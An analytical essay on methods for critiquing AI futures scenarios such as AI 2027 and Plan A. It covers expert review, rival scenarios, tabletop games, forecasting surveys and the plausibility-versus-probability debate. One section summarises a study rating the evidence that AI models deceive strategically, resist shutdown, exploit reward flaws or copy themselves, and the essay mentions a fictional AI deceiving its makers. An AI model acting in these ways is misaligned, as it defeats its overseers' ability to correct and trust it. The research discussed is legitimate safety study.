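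Kokotajlo has largely conceded this point. In August he told Lawfare that one of his "possible regrets" was that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He was also encouraged by a petition that a thousand AI company employees had signed since Plan A came out. It asked for the government to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) included a "domestic-first" version among the rival plans he wanted someone to write out, and linked it to Ngo's essay.

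The two sides still disagree most about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Ngo thinks the scenario assumes too readily that it will be short. He thinks people shown today's AI test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have pictured AIs with enormous political power, far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or at least mass layoffs of office workers. In July 2026 he saw none of these. His favourite explanation is that clever work doesn't automatically lead to progress. Psychology has attracted many brilliant people, yet in his view decades of their research have produced little robust progress in understanding the mind. Large numbers of AI researchers might have the same trouble.

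Kokotajlo was "very unsympathetic" to this objection. He replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the real world, probably the most important one. His reply is strong because a fast takeoff depends much more on AI speeding up AI research than on layoffs.

Events since July have mostly favoured Kokotajlo. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared that month, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. But HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at only 4.0%. The gap that Ngo described has therefore narrowed more in research than in employment. This is consistent with both men's views, since Kokotajlo expects AI research to speed up before most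 other work does, and Ngo lists slow deployment as one possible cause of the gap.

### What the payment implies

Ngo told readers not to treat his essay as fully unbiased, because the AI Futures Project had paid him to develop and write it. He also wrote that the team had not reviewed it, which matters more than the fee. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle, but one who publishes under his own name without needing approval also has a reputation to protect, and Ngo's objections were not gentle.

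A less obvious weakness of the arrangement is that readers see only the objections that survived, not those that led to changes, so they can't judge how thorough the criticism was. Ngo also concentrated on the framing because his disagreements with it made the details hard for him to evaluate, so his essay is no evidence that the details are sound. CFG, another organisation that writes AI scenarios, convened an independent group of experts with varied backgrounds and held structured feedback sessions with them. Such a group can check more aspects of a scenario than one consultant can, though its members usually know the scenario less well.

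Having many reviewers doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, but a misleading graph went unexposed until titotal critiqued the forecasting model two months after the launch.

### Marcus and the eight lottery tickets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is on AI 2027's published list of reviewers and is one of its harshest critics, so being listed doesn't imply agreement. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he praised the authors for wanting to make people act, but called the scenario a work of fiction that gets its force from thriller techniques.

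Marcus's central argument is arithmetical. He supposes that the darker ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a chance of 5%, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight is then

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about four in a hundred billion. Almost all of that tiny figure comes from assuming independence. If the first step has a 5% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is 270 million times higher. Marcus also treats a step that comes late as though it never came. By his own account a late step moves the timeline back, which would spoil the forecast of 2027 but leave the danger in place.

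He was right about the step he discussed most. He doubted that companies would have reliable AI agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of 2025, and at that point AI was speeding up research far less than the story predicted. But he also expected such agents to remain in a "just a demo" phase for years, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated a larger speed-up than the story had predicted for that date.

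Marcus's complaint about mechanisms has held up better. AI 2027 describes five increasingly capable systems without really explaining how anyone would build them. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on data that other copies produce. Marcus points out that this works in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to generate reliable data on the effects of a 30% tariff. It is still unclear whether skill will spread beyond checkable subjects. But the complaint sets too high a standard for a forecast, since forecasters would have to know how to build Agent-3 themselves to explain exactly how it is done.

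He also argues that the scenario speeds up the race it warns about by advertising AI companies to investors and alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. It could have this effect even if all its predictions came true, so the argument is a reason to hesitate before publishing rather than to doubt the forecast.

### Rival scenarios

Marcus complained that AI 2027 contains no serious analysis of alternatives. The prize for rival scenarios was one way to get alternatives. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) responded in June 2025 with *A Medium Scenario*, in which AI transforms society without becoming superintelligent. AI agents become reliable, but their raw intelligence stalls slightly below that of an ordinary smart person, which is enough for most jobs. Young people can't find office work and spend their days on social media filled with AI-made videos and artificial friends.

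The three authors dated their predictions, so some can already be tested. They predicted that hiring for new knowledge work would be down by more than two thirds in autumn 2026, and that unemployment would reach 6% in the winter of 2026–27. With unemployment at 4.0% in November, the 6% figure looks unlikely. They also expected AI research to resist automation well into 2027, which fits badly with METR's assessment. The Jacobian counterexample is weaker evidence against them, because they allowed for superhuman skill wherever a computer can check the answer.

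A rival scenario by a writer called Yitzi exposed a more general fault. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest interrupt the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that each shock might have a 30% chance, so they left each one out of their story because it was more likely not to happen. But if three such shocks are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7³, or 34%. An author who always picks the most likely next event will therefore write a future with fewer interruptions than the real one will probably have.

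Rival scenarios written in response to AI 2027 tend to keep its format and its focus on American AI companies, so they could still leave futures that start elsewhere unexplored.

### Four hours around a table

In a tabletop exercise, players act as the actors in a scenario and decide what to do next. The AI Futures Project has run its four-hour version more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players each time. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that moment because it is the last point where the story still feels to them like a fairly robust prediction.

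Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. In some games, governments do almost nothing and the leading company ends up with the power.

These results can alert an author to a possible move the scenario missed. If a player representing the White House does something the author never considered, the author has to explain why the real White House wouldn't. The results are much less useful for judging how likely anything is. If "a few" world wars means three in 30 games, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, and even that range estimates how often the game produces a world war, not the chance of a real one. The players know that nobody will die, and an American playing China acts on an American's idea of China. The game also can't show whether a real superintelligence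 would obey, because no one at the table knows. And because the game starts with the superhuman coder already built, it can't test whether anybody could build one by that date.

### Do these methods work?

Experiments give some reason to doubt that assigned critics work as well as sincere ones. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue against the majority. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate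 tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held.

Assigned critics can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The experiments do suggest hiring people who already disagree, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project did with Ngo. But those experiments involved short discussions, so they are only indirect evidence about a year of written criticism.

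Another method, the premortem, asks people to imagine that a plan has already failed and to explain why. For Plan A, the exercise might begin, "It is 2036 and the deal collapsed two years ago." The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised premortems, cited *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) when he wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying correct reasons for it.

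The study supports a more modest claim. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Timing made little difference, but certainty had a strong effect. People gave longer explanations for events they took as certain, and more of their reasons were specific incidents. The experiments measured what kind of explanations people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

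A premortem should state the failure as a fact, as in "the deal has collapsed", because that wording will probably produce a longer list of possible causes. But specific incidents also made Tversky and Kahneman's stories seem more probable than they were, so an imagined failure can mislead as much as an imagined success. The list is a set of things to check, and its length doesn't indicate how likely failure is.

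### Where a critic should start

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common objections to its scenario, several of which come in opposite pairs, such as "too fast" and "far too slow". It treats this symmetry as a sign that the scenario is doing something right. This is weak evidence, because opposite objections can both be correct if they concern different parts of the scenario. Sorting objections by what would change in the scenario if they were correct is more informative than counting them.

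A critic can begin by writing the scenario's conclusion in one sentence and listing the steps it needs. The critic can then test a step by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Larsen did some of this himself for Plan A. He writes that the date in January 2030 when companies resume building more capable AI isn't "loadbearing", because they could stay paused for longer. It matters more that governments can eventually agree on whether thieves could steal the models. The table applies the same test to some other steps.

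| Step | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research soon leads to superintelligence | Both endings of AI 2027 and most of the case for Plan A fail; disruption of the kind in *A Medium Scenario* is still possible |
| The United States and China both want a deal | Plan A fails; the domestic-first version may survive |
| The American economy grows by about 80% a year | The citizen's dividend shrinks; the reasons for a deal remain |
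| The handover takes place in 2040 | The date moves |

The critic should then start with the steps that are both doubtful and necessary. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim covers both what will happen and how fast, so a critic can accept the outcome and dispute only the speed.

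The automation of research comes first because the rest of the scenario depends on it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, names self-improving AI as the biggest disagreement and argues that it would overturn any calculation of what AI can't do.

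Steve Newman criticised this step. AI 2027 requires AI to speed up research about 250-fold on the way to superintelligence. As with the weak links in growth models, that is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old speed. Ryan Greenblatt replied that by then the AIs would be better than people at every research task, so the slow part would have to be something other than labour. The obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. The exchange usefully narrowed the dispute to how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same number of chips.

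Other attacks miss their target, including one by the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*. He draws on his experience of making hardware: suppliers send the wrong part, ships from China take three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make, however clever the customer is. These delays are a serious problem for a scenario with many new robots, but they do little to stop AIs from finding better algorithms on chips that already exist.

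Some of a scenario's numbers are uncertain but not worth a long dispute. Kokotajlo and Larsen, who both helped write Plan A, disagree about how much the extra computing power would speed up an intelligence explosion. With a hundredfold increase in computing power, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about five weeks by the ratio Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, and about ten days by the ratio Larsen uses. Both are too short for governments to renegotiate a broken treaty, so the danger is much the same whichever ratio is right.

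The newsletter Faster, Please! proposes a harsher rule for AI 2040. If one key premise is absurd, readers may dismiss the whole scenario, much as a jury may disregard all of a lying witness's testimony. This is fair if the conclusion depends on that premise, but readers who applied the rule to details would have to dismiss almost every scenario ever written.

Objections to a scenario's goals need to be assessed separately from objections that it would fail to meet them. One critic of the AI Futures Project distinguishes reasons Plan A would fail by its authors' own standards from reasons it would destroy things he personally values. Better evidence about chips or treaties could answer the first kind of objection, but probably not the second.

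Critics should also say what would change their minds. The writer Ramez Naam, who considers Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, said he would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AIs plausibly inclined to do harm. Zvi replied that in his experience nobody can meet such requests, because the critic then changes the criteria. Including a number and a date in the criteria would make that harder. Marcus expressed doubt about a specific date, the end of 2025, so anyone can now check how far he was right.

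## Who is qualified to review a scenario of a world nobody has seen?

A critic can find the steps a scenario depends on, but someone still has to judge whether those steps would happen. Authors usually ask experts. A treaty expert has studied many treaties and a chip engineer knows many chip factories, but nobody has experienced a world in which machines do nearly all the work.

### When intuition deserves trust

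In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared two bodies of research that seemed to conflict. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually consider a single plan, picture how it would go and act on it. Other researchers in his tradition had found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Kahneman, however, recalled assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

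Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander who misjudges a roof, for example, finds out within minutes. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether a judgment is accurate. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts among the tasks whose outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Someone who reviews Plan A in 2026 has to wait until 2040 to learn how the whole story turned out, and that provides only one round of practice.

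Waiting to see what happens doesn't always settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has pointed out that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that the statistics needed to check a precise one may no longer be reliable.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On average they did little better than someone who gives every outcome the same odds, and simple extrapolations beat them.

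In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose things that rarely change, which gave forecasters a better chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This may be because a weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists can follow, while a state can collapse in months. If that is right, an expert's opinion on a scenario's chip factories deserves more weight than an expert's opinion on whether its governments survive.

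### What the experts expect

The most detailed survey of expert opinion on AI and growth is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took about eight hours on average.

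The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly American growth. It combines the two groups of AI specialists, as the researchers did.

| | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29 if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49 if AI advances rapidly |
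|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid level only a 14% chance on average, but that doesn't explain the forecasts in the last two columns, because everyone had to assume the rapid level when making them. Assuming that machines surpass people at most tasks raises the median economist's forecast by about one percentage point.

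In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned delay, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. According to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so before.

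Economists know about the delay because they have measured it for several technologies. It is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, because the same economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 if progress was rapid. The survey didn't ask about growth in the 2030s, so it could have missed a boom that ended before the late 2040s. But the economists expected the median household's income in 2050 to be only about 7% higher with rapid progress than in their ordinary forecast, so few of them can have expected a large, widely shared boom.

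Habit probably explains part of the 2050 figure. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers suggest that people may have stayed too close to them. Double-digit growth also has no precedent, but in past economies people did the work. Still, an ageing population and the few tasks that machines do badly (the "weak links" in growth models) could hold growth down for decades, so the economists may be right.

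They were also less certain than the medians suggest. With rapid progress, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. The researchers divided the variance of the 2030 growth forecasts into its sources. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI. Another 16% came from disagreement between economists about the same thing, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level was. For someone reviewing a scenario's growth rate, it is therefore more useful to ask economists what would slow the economy down than whether they believe in the AI. (Some of the 16% may come from economists who pictured different machines when they read the same description.)

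Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from its list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who answered were also less experienced than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference to the results.

### A forecast that nearly came true in three weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

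In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues put roughly even odds on AI matching top human experts before 2028. Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions, since the panel had to predict when more than half its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the first such system. Most of the gap is real disagreement, though, and neither group has ever had feedback on a question like this one.

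The panel does get feedback on shorter-term questions. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon any AI had reached on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes slightly more than one further doubling, yet the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, so progress would have to slow to a quarter of its earlier pace or less. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent in the way one person's forecasts should be, but an author who consults such a panel could ask its members why they expect the slowdown.

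The panel has since become less conservative. In mid-2025, 38% of the experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity. By spring 2026, 53% of the same people thought so.

Asking experts to predict what other experts will conclude can also cause confusion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel because it had misinterpreted answers to such a question. titotal, who had found the errors in AI 2027's forecasting model, published a full explanation of the mistake.

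### One claim at a time

Nobody is an expert on the year 2040, but existing specialists can judge many of a scenario's claims. Dividing the scenario by subject lets each reviewer comment on a field where they have had some feedback on their judgments. The table does this for parts of Plan A.

| Claim | Who can judge it | What they can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Factories can make the gears for 80 million robots by 2032 | Manufacturing engineers | Present output and construction times |
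| Inspectors would notice a large hidden data centre | Chip and arms-control specialists | Tests on existing hardware, decades of nuclear inspections |
| Robot permits could pay for the citizen's dividend | Public finance economists | Arithmetic, results of earlier permit sales |
| Two governments keep the deal for eleven years | Historians and diplomats | Past arms treaties, none of them about AI |
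| AIs remain trustworthy after people hand over control | Nobody yet | Experiments on much weaker systems |

If several people judge the same claim, the most senior can easily sway the rest. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the reviewers anonymous to one another. Each answers the same questions alone. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the reviewers may revise their answers in the next round.

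Reviewers' answers usually move closer together over successive rounds, but this may be because people are tired of defending an unusual view. Suppose that after three rounds, five reviewers give Plan A's deal a 5% chance of lasting and five give it 65%. The average is 35%, which none of them believes. The coordinator should report both groups and what divides them, perhaps whether either government would really bomb the other's data centres. The author then knows which part of the scenario to defend or rewrite.

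The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used parts of this method for its 2025 AI scenarios and published a detailed account. Its staff reduced 25 factors that could shape the future of AI to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Using morphological analysis, the staff ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

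Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG left out people working in industry and gave specialists extra questions about their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. The most useful change came from a disagreement about how an arms race between states would end. The first draft assumed open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings.

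Other parts of the process are less convincing. The experts debated the drafts together online, which gives up the main advantage of Delphi. Kokotajlo and Lifland were on the list, and CFG used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper limit, so any resemblance between the two projects isn't independent confirmation. CFG also dropped some combinations only because policymakers would find them less relevant, so the reviewers didn't necessarily think the missing ones were implausible.

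One of CFG's rules for striking out combinations removed too many. It ruled out worlds without an AI treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both hold if the leader is Chinese, so the rule removed every world without a treaty in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead.

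### Rating the evidence instead of asking for odds

Reviewers who can't give a meaningful probability can still say how good the evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for scenarios in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI. It examines 19 studies that tested AI models for eight properties these scenarios rely on.

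For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether the test measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated each point "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. If any rating was "insufficient", they classed the evidence as speculative. If most were "caution", they classed the property as weakly plausible if the study had found it and weakly implausible if it had not. If most were "reasonable", they classed it as highly plausible or highly implausible instead.

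They then combined the ratings for each property and checked how the results would change with stricter or more lenient marking.

| Property | Assessments | Result | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
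| Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in its reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
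| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" here means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations, not that the property is unlikely. The main limitation is that every experiment took place in artificial conditions, so none of the 25 assessments got "reasonable" on the third question. A study could therefore reach one of the top ratings only with full marks on the other two questions. One did, and it found that models lacked an understanding of their own situation.

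Responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, since that could mean letting an AI try to escape. A rating of this kind therefore depends on the state of research as well as on the danger, and a better experiment could change it without any change in AI. The studies also tested models available up to mid-2025. A reviewer of AI 2027 could use the ratings to show that Agent-4's deception has some basis in experiments on real models, but not to judge whether a much more capable system would deceive its makers.

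The method has a clear advantage over a panel's opinion because anyone who disagrees can point to a particular mark. Uuk and colleagues admit they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results.

### AI models as judges

People can review only a limited number of scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, wanted to compare a huge number of policy combinations, so they used an AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to rewrite the scenario stories and rate them again for each combination. The stories were about 340 words long and described harms from AI in the American media around 2029. The model played a panel of five judges, including a venture capitalist and a worried parent, who scored each story from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected and plausibility.

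To test the model, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 18 stories. The model's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.79 for severity but only 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because there were only 18 stories, the true correlation for plausibility could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The raters were not experts, so the model learned at best to predict what sounds plausible to the public. That is a poor standard for scenarios, since added detail makes a story sound more likely. Agreement between raters was also very low, averaging 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect in a larger set of 234 stories with six or seven raters each.

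Barnett and colleagues discarded a policy combination if a story's plausibility score fell below 3, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. The model that rated the stories also wrote them, and it may have scored them too high. Such a bias would help stories pass a fixed cutoff, even if it cancels out, as they argue, when they compare severity before and after each policy. Two of Anthropic's Claude models gave consistently lower scores in a comparison, so they might have rejected more stories.

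One run for one type of harm took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, which is cheap enough for a first screening. The researchers recommend the method for that purpose and want people to make the decisions.

An AI with a good forecasting record would be a better judge than one that imitates lay readers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a comparison from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the best models were close to the users' combined forecast by May 2026, but professional forecasters were still well ahead. Some researchers have reported that models match the best human forecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that many of these tests used questions whose answers were already known and could leak to the model. Even an excellent record covers only settled questions, so an AI reviewer has no more feedback on life after AGI than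 a human one.

### What approval of the parts leaves open

Expert reviewers can vouch for a claim if they have had feedback on similar claims, under conditions close to those in the scenario. An engineer can say how long people take to build a gear factory, but has much less to go on if a million robots are building it. Reviewers can also check the arithmetic and whether the scenario describes today's evidence fairly. They can't vouch for claims about how a superintelligence would behave, or how a government would treat citizens whose work it no longer needs. On those subjects they can only give reasons for their own views and point out mistakes in the author's reasoning.

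A scenario can fail even after specialists have approved every part of it, because small doubts multiply over many steps and because the parts may not work together. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight ratings into one for loss of control, because there is no tested model of how the rated properties work together. The same problem arises in economics and engineering. A robotics expert may approve 80 million robots provided there is enough electricity, while a power engineer approves the electricity provided robots build the power plants. They can both be right, but neither has checked whether a country with few robots and little spare electricity could get started.

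Reviewers who work separately can also count on the same supply of a resource without noticing the overlap. Suppose the new power plants, data centres and robot factories would each use 40% of the country's supply of transformers in 2031. Three specialists could each find the 40% in their own field reasonable, but the projects together need 120%. Whoever collects the reviews has to pass each expert's conditions on to the others and add up the demand for each resource in every year.

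## Should a scenario be plausible, probable or useful for decisions?

Two reviewers can agree on every fact in a scenario and still disagree about whether it is good, because one accepts anything that could happen and the other wants something that probably will. A planner may care about neither, as long as the scenario exposes a weakness in a plan. Climate scientists have argued about these standards for years. Their dispute over a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5 is the best-documented case of readers judging a scenario by a different standard from the one its authors intended.

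### The case for plausibility

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to think it could occur. It treats plausibility as separate from probability, consistency and desirability. For Plan A's deal between the United States and China, the evidence includes past arms treaties and existing ways of monitoring chips. A reviewer can examine that evidence without deciding whether the deal has a 5% or a 15% chance of happening.

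Probabilities also require a complete list of outcomes, which is why Shell left them out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. An author who gives four AI scenarios odds that add up to 100% is claiming that nothing else can happen. Adding "something else" as a fifth outcome completes the list, but nobody has a good way to estimate its probability. *Storylines*, a 2018 paper on climate risk, recommends exploring the boundaries of what is plausible to guard against both surprise and false precision.

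*Understanding “plausibility”* finds no consensus on how to define or apply the term, and Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, notes that earlier research had hardly examined how users judge plausibility. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the newest set of climate scenarios, call a future plausible if its likelihood is not negligible. That definition depends on an unstated threshold, so two reviewers who both give an AI takeover a 2% chance will disagree about whether it is plausible if only one of them considers 2% negligible.

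Plausibility is harder to judge for later events in a story. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the term "plausibility squared" for judging what is plausible inside a world that is itself imagined (Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility²*). To assess Plan A's citizen's dividend of 2035, for example, a reviewer has to accept six years of an imagined treaty and then ask what voters living under it would want.

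### The case for probability

Suppose a city can afford only one of two precautions, each against a different danger. They cost the same, and each would prevent a loss of 100. The city has no basis for choosing if it knows only that both dangers are plausible. Once it knows that one has a 30% chance of happening and the other 3%, it can choose the precaution against the likelier danger, which prevents an expected loss of 30 rather than 3.

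The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, argues that climate scenarios should come with probabilities. Without them, it says, policymakers can't tell a remote danger from a pressing one, and investors can't calculate what an asset is worth, because its price depends on expected future income. The institute accepts that ordinary financial scenarios often lack probabilities too. But readers can compare an imaginary recession with decades of real ones, and they have no such record for a post-AGI scenario.

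When a scenario comes without a probability, readers still supply their own, and a vivid story tends to raise it. If the author gives a figure, such as 5%, readers can at least disagree with it.

Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, considers it a misuse of the idea of deep uncertainty to reply, as researchers often do, that the distant future is too uncertain for numbers. People often trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight simply meant subjective probability and hoped to put it on a scientific footing. Someone with no data on past AGIs can still state the odds at which they would bet, as MacAskill and Moll did on economic growth.

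Such numbers can be unreliable, though. Forecasters' dates for AGI differ by about two decades, so a government's plans would depend heavily on whose forecast it chose. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) warns against both putting unjustified numbers on uncertainty and overlooking possibilities that matter.

An author can use both plausibility and probability in the same scenario. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the field has separated the two too sharply, though they call their conclusions tentative. An author could reasonably use plausibility to decide which stories to write, then give probabilities for a few important events in each.

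### Why an unlikely future can matter more

Imagine a planner with descriptions of two futures. One has a 60% chance, but she would do the same things whether or not it was coming, so for planning purposes the description is worth nothing. The other has a 5% chance and would cost her 100. A precaution costing 1 would prevent the whole loss, and she hadn't thought of it before reading the description. Her expected gain from taking it is

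0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4.

The precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 1%, so she doesn't need to know whether it is 3% or 8%. Experts who disagree about that can still give her the same advice. If the precaution worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%.

This is the basic argument for judging a scenario by its usefulness. It makes precise probabilities less important but not irrelevant. If someone brings the planner a hundred such dangers, each with a 0.5% chance, she will spend 100 on precautions to avoid expected losses of only 50.

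The example also shows why a single cutoff for plausibility can't suit every decision. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the same precaution would be worth taking at any chance above 0.01%, which most people would call negligible.

### How robust decision making works

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to use RAND's combat simulations to predict the coming war. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. RAND researchers later argued that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

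Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from that kind of question. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), replace "What will the long-term future bring?" with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. The method has four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
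2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, compare the cost and effect of the possible changes, and repeat the process if necessary.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water. It had not considered climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure wherever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed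 in about 120 of the 200 futures.

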